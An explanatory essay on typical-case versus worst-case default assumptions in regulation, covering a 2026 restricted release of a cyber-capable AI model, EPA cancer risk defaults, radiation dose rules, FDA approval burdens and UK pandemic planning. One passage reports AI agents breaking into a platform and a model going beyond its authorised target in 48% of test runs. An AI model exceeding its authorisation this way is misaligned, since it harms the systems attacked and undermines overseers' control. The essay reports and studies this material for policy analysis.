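# Typical-Case and Worst-Case Assumptions in Regulating New AI Capabilities

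## What a regulator must assume about a technology without a record

Regulators usually judge a product by its record, such as trial results for a medicine or accident reports for an aircraft. A technology with a new ability has almost no record, but officials must still decide who may use it and on what terms. They can assume that it will behave as comparable technologies usually have, or that it may cause severe harm that nobody has yet ruled out and that the rules should prepare for. Regulators of chemicals, radiation and medicines have argued over this choice for decades. It now comes up whenever a company finishes an artificial intelligence (AI) model, the trained program behind a chatbot or software agent, that can do something earlier models could not.

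### The decision about GPT-5.6

In June 2026 OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model so far at finding and exploiting software flaws. Outside testers had probed it and the White House had seen a preview, but it had no record of public use. On 24 June OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

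The officials had little procedure to follow. On 2 June, President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* had given agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models". These are models that are among the most capable in existence at a given time and whose skill at cyberattack and cyberdefence passes a classified threshold. Under the scheme, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme did not yet exist in late June, but officials could compare the new model with Mythos, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. They and OpenAI regarded the two as "on par", according to *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026), a CNN report in Egypt Independent.

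*OpenAI set to launch most capable GPT model after delay* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department export order on 12 June led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every user, and that the government lifted the curbs about three weeks later, after Anthropic added protections. With GPT-5.6, officials took a middle course between trying to stop the launch and letting it go ahead as planned. At their request, OpenAI began on 26 June with a preview for around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). A Commerce Department testing office then examined the model further, and the public launch followed on 9 July. A White House official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that "no such permission is required or granted", and the executive order rules out compulsory licensing. But OpenAI kept a finished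 product from most of its customers for thirteen days because officials asked.

Federal inaction would also have been a decision, because the model would have gone to the general public at once. That makes sense only if the chance of serious harm was small enough to accept. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) compares the policymaker to a pedestrian at a crossing, who must either walk or wait. American agencies have often assumed that a risk was acceptably small without saying so. Phillips-Robins notes that some of the climate models behind the government's estimate of the cost of carbon emissions left out extreme outcomes, and that the Supreme Court has in some circumstances let agencies treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero. Agencies should have to justify an estimate of zero as they would any other.

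### The two defaults

A *default assumption* is what a regulator takes to be true until evidence about the particular case shows otherwise. A *typical-case default* sits at the most likely or average behaviour of the technology. A *worst-case default* sits at a severe outcome that nobody has ruled out. An official who adopts the second need not think the outcome likely. (Which severe outcomes deserve a place in planning is a separate problem, and governments often settle it by agreeing on a "reasonable worst case".)

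OpenAI applied a worst-case default to its next model, GPT-6 Astra. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous abilities, a model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out novel attacks from only a high-level goal. While still testing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it scaled up the testing of its protections to match. On 3 September, the company reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra met the threshold.

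### What "typical" can describe

People who call an AI model typically harmless may be talking about its behaviour, its capability or the harm that results from its use. The same model can be harmless by one of these measures but not by another.

A test that imitates ordinary use can miss rare behaviour. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company built a test of whether a model stuck on a hard or impossible task would overstep its instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the protections of the commercial product, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time. Astra did so in 0% of cases, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. But if the true rate were 1%, a run of 300 independent trials would still show no oversteps about one time in twenty (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), and a million such tasks would produce about ten thousand.

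Capability is what a model can do when somebody pushes it. Developers measure it with *capability evaluations*, which set the model tasks under controlled conditions and score the results. In one evaluation, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol attack the browsers Chromium and Firefox. The model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete, working attack by itself "under the conditions tested", and OpenAI placed it below the Critical threshold. Such a failure shows only that the model did not succeed in one set-up. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI conceded that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave that uncertainty as a reason for releasing the model in phases. Astra combined the clean score on overstepping with the first Critical rating for cyber capability. Two people who each read only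 one of these results would form opposite ideas of the model.

Harm depends on the model, but also on who gets hold of it, what they want, how fast defenders repair their systems, and what *safeguards* keep its capabilities from doing damage. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI trained the model to refuse prohibited requests, ran automatic checks that could pause an answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation, and examined accounts whose activity looked suspicious. The company also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many situations.

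Such measures work only while the developer runs the model. Some developers publish *open weights*, the numbers set in training that make up the model. Anyone with enough hardware can then run a copy and retrain it to stop refusing. Anthropic could switch off Mythos 5 for every user in June 2026, but no developer can do that with weights that strangers have already downloaded. Good behaviour at release is therefore a less reliable guide to later harm when a model's weights are open, and capability is a more reliable one.

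### False alarms, missed hazards and expected value

A regulator can err by restricting something safe (a *false alarm*) or by allowing something harmful (a *missed hazard*). On the same evidence, a stricter rule produces fewer missed hazards but more false alarms. OpenAI faced the same trade-off in its product, where automatic checks sometimes blocked legitimate security work because looking for a flaw to repair it can begin the same way as looking for one to exploit it. The company used the preview to learn how often this happened and whether the checks stopped misuse.

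Regulators seldom get feedback that good. A missed hazard tends to become visible eventually, but a false alarm is hard to recognise, because nobody can observe whether a product would have caused harm while it is off the market. Nobody can now tell whether thirteen days of limited access to GPT-5.6 prevented an attack or only delayed useful work.

A regulator can weigh the two errors by *expected value*, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that a short delay costs users $50 million, and that an immediate release might lead to misuse costing $10 billion, which the delay would prevent entirely. If the probability of that misuse is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss from releasing at once is $10 million, and the delay costs more than it saves. At 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100 million and the delay is worthwhile. A regulator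 who cannot tell which probability is closer to the truth cannot use this calculation to decide.

### Thin tails and fat tails

A *tail outcome* is one that is rare and far from typical. How much such outcomes affect an average depends on the subject. If the tallest man on record, at 272 centimetres, is added to a group of a thousand men with an average height of 175 centimetres, the average rises by about one millimetre. If Covid-19, for which Phillips-Robins gives an estimated toll of 22 million, is added to a thousand disease outbreaks that killed a hundred people each, the average rises from 100 deaths to about 22,000, although the typical outbreak still kills a hundred. Epidemic deaths have a *fat tail*, meaning that extreme outcomes are common enough and large enough to dominate the average.

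A typical-case default is harder to apply to epidemics than to heights. The most likely height and the average height are nearly the same, so it hardly matters which one a regulator means by "typical", but for epidemics the two values differ by a factor of more than two hundred in this example. A short record makes the problem worse. If one outbreak in a thousand reaches the scale of Covid-19, a list of fifty outbreaks has a 95% chance of containing none that large, and its average will then be misleadingly low.

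No one can yet tell from the data whether harm from AI models is distributed like heights or like epidemics. Cyberattacks resemble epidemics in one way, since a single flaw can expose every machine that runs the same software. Phillips-Robins advises agencies that face possible fat tails to keep calculating costs and benefits, but to rely also on a reasoned argument in words.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

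Calculating an expected value requires probabilities. The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), used the word *risk* only for chances that people can measure. If a drug gave 200 of 10,000 patients in a trial a rash, the next patient has about a 2% risk of getting one.

Under *Knightian uncertainty*, people can name the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. In 1937, John Maynard Keynes gave as examples the prospect of a European war and the obsolescence of a new invention, and wrote that on such matters "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

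Under *bounded uncertainty*, analysts can defend only a range of probabilities. They might agree that the chance of the $10 billion misuse is between 1% and 20%. That range would justify the delay in the example above, since even 1% of $10 billion exceeds $50 million. A range from 0.1% to 20% would not settle whether the delay is justified.

In a state of *ignorance*, people do not even know what the possible outcomes are. The chemists who introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 were looking for gases that were neither flammable nor toxic. Nobody considered damage to the ozone layer, a danger that Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland first described in 1974.

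Some economists think a probability is always available. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a number to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. For example, a commuter who boards the subway evidently thinks an attack that day is very unlikely. Phillips-Robins applies this to government and concludes that unquantifiable uncertainty is incoherent in practical policymaking. A related argument is that people's probabilities must be consistent with one another if they are to avoid sets of bets that are sure to lose money (a "Dutch book"). Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if an event happens, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not, spends $1.20 to receive exactly $1.

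The argument shows that an official's probabilities should be consistent, but it doesn't supply them. A 0.1% chance of disaster and a 99.9% chance of none are consistent, as are 20% and 80%, yet in the example above the two estimates lead to opposite decisions. A probability inferred from a choice also describes the person who made it, and may have little to do with the technology. Friedman's point is strongest against officials who believe they have avoided taking a view by declining to estimate. For those who accept that some probabilities are missing, decision theorists have proposed other rules, such as maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

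Uncertainty about a single AI model can take several forms. Testers can measure how often the model refuses requests from a fixed list. They may be able to estimate a range for the chance that a skilled group gets past its safeguards. But if the model has an ability that no earlier model had, people may eventually use that ability in ways nobody has thought to list.

### The case for each starting point

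The central question is which default a regulator should start from when a new AI capability appears, and how much evidence should justify abandoning it. In the American scheme, outsiders can see neither the default nor the evidence threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the executive order contains no public definition of a covered frontier model, and that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026) reports that the administration finalised its testing framework in August 2026 without publishing it. The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses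 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

One argument for assuming the typical case is that disasters are easy to imagine, but it is nearly impossible to prove that a general-purpose program could never contribute to one. A worst-case default that demands such proof is effectively a permanent ban. Restriction also harms people. OpenAI objected that limited access keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, among others. The company has an interest in this argument because it sells those tools, but flaws that defenders have not found do stay open to attackers. Some evidence also comes only from wide use, because a preview with 20 companies cannot reveal what millions of people will try.

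Supporters of worst-case assumptions reply that a missed hazard may do far more harm than a false alarm, and that if the distribution of harms has a fat tail, the early record will probably show little harm whether or not the technology is dangerous. Tests can show that a model has at least a certain level of capability, but they can't rule out more. With Astra, the severe assumption proved correct, and a developer that had assumed the opposite would have had to strengthen its protections late. That is only one case, in which a company was judging its own product. Still, the restricted phase of GPT-5.6 lasted less than two weeks, which suggests that a worst-case default need not be very burdensome if officials use the delay to test the model and are willing to lift the restriction when the results come in.

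## Default assumptions in chemical, radiation and drug regulation

Whether officials lift a restriction depends on what evidence they will accept and who has to produce it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to settle both questions for industrial chemicals decades before anyone raised them about AI. Nobody had measured the effects of most of those chemicals on humans, so the agency wrote down general assumptions and applied them until someone showed that a particular chemical did not fit them.

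### Default options and the burden of persuasion

The usual definition of a default option comes from *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, a 1983 National Research Council report that regulators call the Red Book. The report defines it as the option an agency chooses, as a matter of risk assessment policy, because it appears to be "the best choice in the absence of data to the contrary". In 1994 a second committee reviewed how EPA had applied the idea to hazardous air pollutants. The National Academies' *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment*, part of that review, takes its main example from EPA's 1986 cancer guidelines, under which the agency assumed that at low doses the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose.

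EPA used the straight-line model without claiming to know that it was correct. The model had reasonable support in data and theory, and it gave higher risk estimates than most plausible alternatives. EPA had also decided, as a matter of policy, to lean towards caution when it could not tell which model was right.

A default determines who loses when the evidence is missing or inconclusive. A company that believes its chemical is harmless below a certain dose has to persuade EPA, and if it can't, EPA keeps its straight-line model. With the opposite default, EPA would have to show that low doses do harm, and a lack of evidence would favour the company. Lawyers call such assumptions rebuttable presumptions, and some AI laws contain them. The 1994 committee thought EPA was right to publish its defaults. Without them, officials could choose a model for each chemical according to whether regulating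 it was politically convenient.

### A cancer assessment step by step

In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser followed an EPA cancer assessment through its stages. In the first stage, estimating emissions, the agency often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, though few did. It also assumed that new dyes would stay in use for 40 years, more than three times their average commercial life. Early estimates tended to be the least reliable. When EPA decided in the late 1970s to give priority to benzene from one type of chemical plant, it relied on emission estimates about five times higher than its final ones.

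The next stage is estimating exposure. A computer model predicts how the substance spreads, and analysts who lacked local data tended to assume unfavourable weather or soil conditions. To calculate the "maximum individual risk", EPA assumed that a person spends their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot.

The next step is the dose-response relationship, the link between the amount a person takes in and the chance of cancer. Laboratories give animals very large doses because a test on fifty rats cannot reveal a risk of 1 in 10,000. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of rats develop tumours at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day (mg/kg) and none do at 5 mg/kg. A straight line from the higher dose down to zero gives a risk of 0.2% per mg/kg, so a regulator who accepts a risk of one in a million must limit exposure to 0.0005 mg/kg. The absence of tumours at 5 mg/kg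 is consistent with this line, which predicts tumours in 1% of rats at that dose, because a group of fifty would then show none about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6). EPA also used the steepest line that the data allowed at 95% confidence instead of the best-fitting one, which usually doubled or tripled the risk estimate.

The last stage converts animal results into estimates of human risk. EPA scaled doses by body surface area. Scaling by body weight would have given risk estimates about 13 times lower from mouse data and six times lower from rat data, and studies of chemicals tested in several species gave little reason to prefer either method. The agency also took its figures from the most sensitive group of animals and counted benign tumours together with malignant ones. EPA rewrote its cancer guidelines in 2005 but kept straight-line extrapolation to low doses as the default for chemicals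 whose mechanism is unknown.

### Safety factors

For harms other than cancer, regulators usually assume that there is a threshold dose below which no harm occurs. They take the highest dose at which test animals showed no ill effect and divide it by *safety factors*. One factor of 10 allows for people being more sensitive than the animals, and another for some people being more sensitive than others. If the no-effect dose is 5 mg/kg a day, the limit is 5 ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.05 mg/kg a day, or 3.5 mg a day for a 70 kg adult. Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed this hundredfold margin in 1954, largely as a rule of thumb. For pesticide residues in food, Congress added a third factor of 10 in 1996 to protect infants and children, which would lower the limit in this example to 0.005 mg/kg a day. EPA may use a different margin only if reliable data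 show that it is safe for infants and children.

The two methods give very different limits for the invented chemical from the same rat data. With a threshold and two safety factors, the limit is 0.05 mg/kg. Under the straight-line method, that dose carries a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000, and the limit for a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 is a hundred times lower, at 0.0005 mg/kg. The difference comes entirely from the assumption about doses at which nobody has observed an effect.

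### Whether caution compounds

EPA's defaults were *conservative*, which in risk assessment means they were more likely to overstate a risk than to understate it. Nichols and Zeckhauser objected that the overstatements multiply. If a risk is the product of five independent factors, and analysts set each at only twice its expected value, the result is 2⁵ = 32 times the expected risk. Each choice may look sensible, but the official who receives the final number will have little idea how much it overstates the risk. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, one group of analysts tried just two plausible values for each of three factors, and their highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. Nobody could say which combination was best, but EPA's procedure would have picked the one that gave the highest estimate.

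The more serious complaint about conservative estimates is that they overstate some risks more than others, which can lead officials to rank dangers wrongly. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as B, but analysts overstate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. B will then look two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who bans B may drive people to use more of A. Something like this nearly happened in 1985, when EPA wanted to cut the lead in gasoline and critics warned that refiners would add more benzene, a carcinogen. EPA had estimated the benzene risk by extrapolating in a straight line from workers' exposures more than a thousand times higher. For lead, it had counted only effects seen near everyday levels, and its estimate of heart disease deaths covered only white men aged 40 to 59. The rule survived, partly because even the inflated benzene estimate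 was small.

Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted officials to use the expected value of a risk instead of a conservative estimate. If scientists see a 90% chance that a risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the expected risk is about 2 in 100,000. That is a fifth of the conservative estimate of 1 in 10,000, but nearly twice the most likely value.

The risk analyst Adam Finkel, in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989), replied that critics had exaggerated the exaggeration. Some of them reasoned that if each of five inputs has a 5% chance of being too low, the final estimate has only a 1 in 3 million chance of being too low (0.05^5). But that is the chance that all five are too low together, and one badly underestimated input can be enough. Finkel calculated that with three inputs of a common statistical shape, the lognormal, the true chance is about 1 in 500.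 (He set this against the five-input figure. For three inputs the critics' method gives 1 in 8,000, so the error is real but smaller than his comparison suggests.)

This correction does not change the factor of 32, because Nichols and Zeckhauser were comparing estimates with expected values and made no claim about how often an estimate would be too low. Their argument depends on how far a cautious input lies above its expected value, which depends on how uncertain the input is. If lognormal inputs are typically off by a factor of 2, the 95th percentile is about two and a half times the expected value, and using it for five such inputs overstates the risk by a factor of about 90. If they are typically off by a factor of 25, a few enormous possible values raise the expected value to roughly the 95th percentile, so there is almost no overstatement to compound. The objection is therefore strongest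 for moderately uncertain quantities such as factory output, and much weaker where scientists barely know the order of magnitude, as is usual with something new.

Finkel also replied that assessors left things out, and that many of the omissions lowered their estimates. The standard method treated everyone as equally susceptible to cancer. On his preliminary figures, 5% of people are about 25 times more susceptible than the average person, and 1% are about 100 times more so, so an estimate that is right for the average person would be far too low for them. The straight line was not always the cautious choice either. For vinyl chloride, a line drawn from high-dose animals gave a potency nine times lower than one drawn from low-dose animals, because the enzyme that turns the chemical into a carcinogen was already at full capacity at high doses.

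So cautious assumptions may make up for missing ones, but they may not, and because the gaps differ from one chemical to the next, the problem of uneven conservatism remains. Finkel conceded this, and also that always using the most alarming animal test discourages companies from paying for further tests. His argument that no neutral number exists was stronger. Reporting the 95th percentile treats an underestimate as 19 times as bad as an overestimate, and reporting the median is also a value judgement, because it treats the two as equally bad.

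### The evidence needed to set a default aside

A *departure standard* is the kind and amount of evidence needed to set a default aside. As of 1994, EPA had never clearly stated one. The committee found that, in practice, EPA departed from a default when knowledgeable scientists agreed that the evidence justified it.

One of EPA's departures from its default assumptions concerned kidney tumours in male rats exposed to unleaded gasoline or certain other chemicals. Researchers found that the chemicals bind to a protein that male rats make in quantity and that nobody has detected in humans. The bound protein builds up in the kidney and damages it, which leads to tumours. In 1991 EPA stopped counting such tumours as evidence of danger to people, but only for chemicals that met every one of a list of criteria. The toxicologist Ronald Melnick challenged this decision, suggesting that the protein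 might merely carry poisons into the kidney, in which case other proteins could do the same in humans.

Industry scientists built a model of how mice and people break down the solvent methylene chloride, and EPA used it to lower its estimate of the chemical's risk by a factor of about nine. For each of the model's 46 biological quantities, EPA used a single best estimate. When two government scientists reran the model with plausible ranges instead, they found a more than 5% chance that the risk estimate should have gone up. EPA had adopted more detailed science but lost some of its earlier caution, without anyone deciding to remove it.

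The 1994 committee could not agree on what the standard should be. In the National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, Finkel, a committee member, proposed that EPA list the models that knowledgeable scientists consider plausible and adopt the one that tends to give the highest risk. A model that gave a lower risk could replace it only when there was general consensus that the new model was the most cautious of the plausible ones. In effect, its supporters would have to show that the old default was no longer plausible.

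Roger McClellan and Warner North replied in the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*. They did not object to starting with cautious defaults, but they did object to using caution as the test for departing from them, because that set the standard so high that nobody would pay for the research needed to meet it. Their example was formaldehyde. Extrapolating linearly from the rats with the highest exposure, EPA would have expected 15 tumours at 2 parts per million, but there were none. The first upper estimate of human risk at 1 part per million was 1.6%. Measurements of how much formaldehyde reaches the tissue of the nose, first in rats and then in monkeys, lowered it to 0.033%, a 48-fold reduction. McClellan and North also preferred to give officials a description of the possibilities and their probabilities rather than any single number, whether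 cautious or central.

The committee did not choose between them. Many members thought the choice depended on how society weighs lives against money, which elected officials should decide. They thought a recommendation from scientists would disguise policy as science. Others replied that making no recommendation was also a policy choice.

Fifteen years later, the National Academies' *Science and Decisions* (2009) proposed an intermediate standard, under which EPA would depart from a default when the alternative is "clearly superior", meaning that its plausibility clearly exceeds the default's. A challenger would not have to prove the default implausible. *Science and Decisions* also drew attention to defaults that EPA applied without stating them. EPA often assessed untested chemicals as if they carried no risk, the same unstated assumption that Phillips-Robins criticised in other agencies.

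Another of Finkel's arguments for starting from caution, and perhaps his best, is that companies have the money and the motive to look for evidence that their products are safer than regulators assume, while few people have a comparable motive to look for evidence that the products are more dangerous. A cautious default therefore gives companies a reason to fund the research, whereas an optimistic one would leave it to whoever might be harmed. This works only if companies believe they can meet the standard for departing from the default, so McClellan and North's worry about how high that standard is applies here too.

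### Radiation at doses too low to measure

Radiation regulators have far better human data but still need a default for low doses. Among survivors of the atomic bombings, cancer risk rises roughly in proportion to dose, down to about 100 milligrays, which for gamma rays equals 100 millisieverts (mSv). Below that, chance variation and small biases in the studies increasingly hide any effect. Regulators assume that risk stays proportional to dose all the way down to zero, which they call the *linear no-threshold model*.

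Larger studies can do little about this. The International Commission on Radiological Protection estimates the risk of fatal cancer at about 5% per sievert (1,000 mSv). If 100,000 people each received 1 mSv, the US annual limit for a member of the public from a licensed facility, the model would predict five extra deaths. About 20,000 of those people would die of solid cancers anyway, and chance alone could easily shift that number by more than a hundred.

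The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the model in 1991 as a matter of policy, while acknowledging that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer. In 2015 it received three petitions to abandon the model, chiefly on the theory that a little radiation is good for people. The burden of persuasion was on the petitioners, and the NRC refused them in 2021 because it saw no compelling evidence for the theory and no support from the main scientific advisory bodies.

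Under the linear model, every bit of dose adds some risk, so a second rule requires operators to keep exposure "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even below the legal limit. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the model and the rule. The Department of Energy dropped ALARA in January 2026 without a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In July the NRC proposed removing it too, while keeping its main dose limits. The agency would also keep the linear model in a narrower role, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026). In place of ALARA, operators would take prescribed steps that become stricter as workers' doses approach the limit.

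The proposal was not yet a final rule when Brumfiel (2026) reported on it in late August in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*. Public comments closed on 31 August. In one of the last, the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), former EPA staff asked the commission to start again or drop the changes. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance supported keeping the linear model, as McGuire explains, but had concerns about other parts of the proposal.

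An agency can consistently keep a cautious assumption about the facts while relaxing the requirements based on it. The NRC argues that ALARA has no clear stopping point, and that operators commonly spend more to avoid a unit of dose than the reduction is worth by the agency's own benchmark. This objection is about cost, and it could be right even if risk rises in direct proportion to dose. But in its draft analysis, the NRC estimates that the whole industry would save about $9.5 million a year, which is little for a change of this size, although the estimate omits some benefits.

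Other parts of the commission's case fit the linear model less well. The commission has said that its limits are well below the levels associated with health effects (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). Under the linear model, however, every dose has an effect, even if it is too small to detect. The NRC was also reluctant to act on evidence for stricter limits. Research suggests that radiation harms the lens of the eye at lower doses than scientists had thought, and a national advisory council has recommended cutting the annual limit for workers' eyes from 150 to 50 mSv. The commission called the findings preliminary and did not change the limit.

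### Drugs and the burden of proof

Chemical and radiation regulators mostly use defaults to estimate a risk, whereas drug law uses one to decide whether a product may be sold. A company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until it has shown the FDA that the medicine is safe and effective. Congress required evidence of safety in 1938, after a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people. It added effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 children, most of them in Europe. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the American market, at first because she thought the safety data were inadequate and later also because she worried about nerve damage. She did not know about the birth defects when she first refused it. Requiring the manufacturer to prove safety therefore protected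 people from a harm that nobody at the agency had yet thought of, and that a rule based on a list of known dangers would have missed.

The FDA applies the opposite default to dietary supplements. Since 1994, companies have been able to sell most supplements without approval, and the FDA must show that a product is unsafe before removing it. In 1997 the agency proposed restrictions on ephedra, a herbal stimulant linked to heart attacks and strokes, and in 2004 it banned ephedra supplements.

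Requiring proof beforehand causes harms that are harder to see. Nichols and Zeckhauser pointed out that new products have to be proved safe while existing ones are presumed safe until shown otherwise, so people may go on using a dangerous product while a safer replacement is delayed. In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (2015), an article about the FDA, Kip Viscusi and Zeckhauser call missed hazards, such as the approval of a harmful drug, errors of commission, and they call false alarms errors of omission. They argue that the agency gives too much weight to errors of commission, partly because people dislike risks whose probabilities are unclear. The agency also has an incentive to do so, since patients harmed by an approved drug can be identified and can complain to Congress, while those who die waiting for an unapproved one seldom know that it would have saved them.

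AIDS was an exception because patients knew which drugs they were waiting for. They protested, and in 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which lets it accept an early sign of benefit, such as a change in a blood test, if the company carries out further trials after the drug goes on sale. The ban on unapproved drugs stayed in place, and only the standard for departing from it changed. That standard is lower still in a declared public health emergency, when the FDA may authorise a product if it is reasonable to believe that it "may be effective" and that its likely benefits outweigh its risks. On 28 March 2020, the FDA used this standard to allow hospitals to give hydroxychloroquine to Covid-19 patients. It withdrew the permission on 15 June, after trial results suggested the drug was unlikely to help.

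## Choosing which bad outcome to plan for

The FDA had trial results to act on when it withdrew its permission for hydroxychloroquine, but officials who prepare for a pandemic or a reactor accident have to act before the event. If they assume the worst case by default, they must say which worst case they mean, because someone can always describe a worse one. In a country of 60 million people, an influenza pandemic that made half the population ill and killed 2.5% of the sick would cause 750,000 deaths. A virus that infected everyone and killed half of them would cause 30 million. Nobody can prove that such a virus will never appear, and about half of the people with confirmed H5N1 bird flu have died.

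"The worst case" has no definite meaning until someone sets a limit on what counts as plausible. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who defends a form of maximin, applies it only to credible threats. British emergency planners set the limit as a minimum probability. American environmental regulators required a worst-case analysis without stating any limit, then eight years later replaced that requirement with a test of scientific evidence. Nuclear regulators specified accidents that a plant must survive.

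### The reasonable worst case and swine flu

British officials plan for emergencies with a *reasonable worst case*, which they define as "a challenging yet plausible manifestation of the risk" (quoted in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, Hallett, 2024). For influenza, they drew on the pandemics of the twentieth century to assume that up to half the population would have symptoms and up to 2.5% of those people would die. In a 2014 risk assessment sheet (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024), officials combined the two figures to reach about 750,000 deaths. They admitted that a pandemic was "relatively unlikely" to reach the top of both ranges. Nichols and Zeckhauser had criticised EPA for multiplying cautious assumptions in the same way, though the British officials were at least open about doing so.

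In July 2009, a few months after a new H1N1 influenza virus ("swine flu") reached Britain, the government published a separate reasonable worst case for that virus. It assumed that 30% of the population would fall ill and that 0.35% of the sick would die, which came to 65,000 deaths. Officials cut the figure to 19,000 in September and to 1,000 in October. The virus killed 457 people in the UK and made about 800,000 ill, according to Williams (2010). The July scenario overstated the number of cases by a factor of about 23 and the death rate among the sick by a factor of about six, so it overstated deaths by a factor of about 140.

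A worst case is supposed to be higher than the likely outcome, so the gap alone doesn't show that the planners were wrong. But many people mistook the figure for a forecast. The government conceded this in its *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* (2011), and blamed the word "reasonable" and the failure to indicate how unlikely an even worse outcome was. When a government publishes a planning figure without a probability, readers have to guess how likely it is, and many will assume the government expects it.

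The severe scenario also shaped what officials did. In *The 2009 influenza pandemic*, an independent review for the government, Hine (2010) reports that several contributors said it was hard to switch from a plan built for a worse pandemic to a more proportionate response. Health workers kept testing suspected cases, tracing contacts and handing out preventive drugs for longer than some experts thought useful. Hine also heard that these measures had kept up public confidence and might have slowed the early spread. The response cost £1.2 billion, which she judged proportionate. Williams reports that more than half of this went on preparations such as vaccine contracts and stocks of drugs and masks.

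Hine also found that the government had a worst case of 750,000 deaths but had not decided whether to pay to be ready for it. She asked ministers to choose the number of deaths they meant to plan for. In a 2016 risk sheet, also released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials told local planners to prepare for 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths and to expect national help with anything closer to 750,000. Even after officials agree on a worst case, they still have to decide how much of it to prepare for.

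### One scenario for every pandemic

In the national risk assessments of 2014 and 2016, officials left out any event with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years. In 2019 they left out events with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance over one to two years. Both rules come to somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000 a year, so the limit on plausibility barely moved. Officials put the annual chance of an influenza pandemic at 3%, thousands of times above it. For infectious diseases, they settled on two scenarios:

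| Assessment | Pandemic influenza: deaths | Pandemic influenza: people ill | Other emerging disease: deaths | Other emerging disease: people ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 50% of the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

The figure rose from 750,000 to 820,000 only because the population had grown from 30 million to 32.8 million. Both figures are 2.5% of the population, so the increase did not reflect any new worry about influenza.

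In 2013 a committee of experts on dangerous pathogens advised the health department that an outbreak of a new respiratory disease was likely, but that nobody could yet estimate its impact or say more about its likelihood. The department nevertheless arrived at a figure of about 200 deaths, using a single precedent, the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, which killed 774 people worldwide. Covid-19, caused by a relative of the SARS virus, contributed to more than 235,000 deaths in the UK by the end of 2023, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* (2024). That is over a thousand times the emerging-disease figure and less than a third of the influenza figure, even though lockdowns and vaccines held the toll down.

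Hallett, a former judge who chairs the inquiry, concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Officials made the mistake after applying the probability threshold, when they chose one scenario, influenza, to represent every disease that could cause a pandemic. The threshold itself can hardly explain why they left out coronaviruses. Two dangerous ones, SARS and MERS, had emerged within about ten years of each other, and nobody could reasonably have put the chance of a third that spread more easily below 1 in 100,000 a year.

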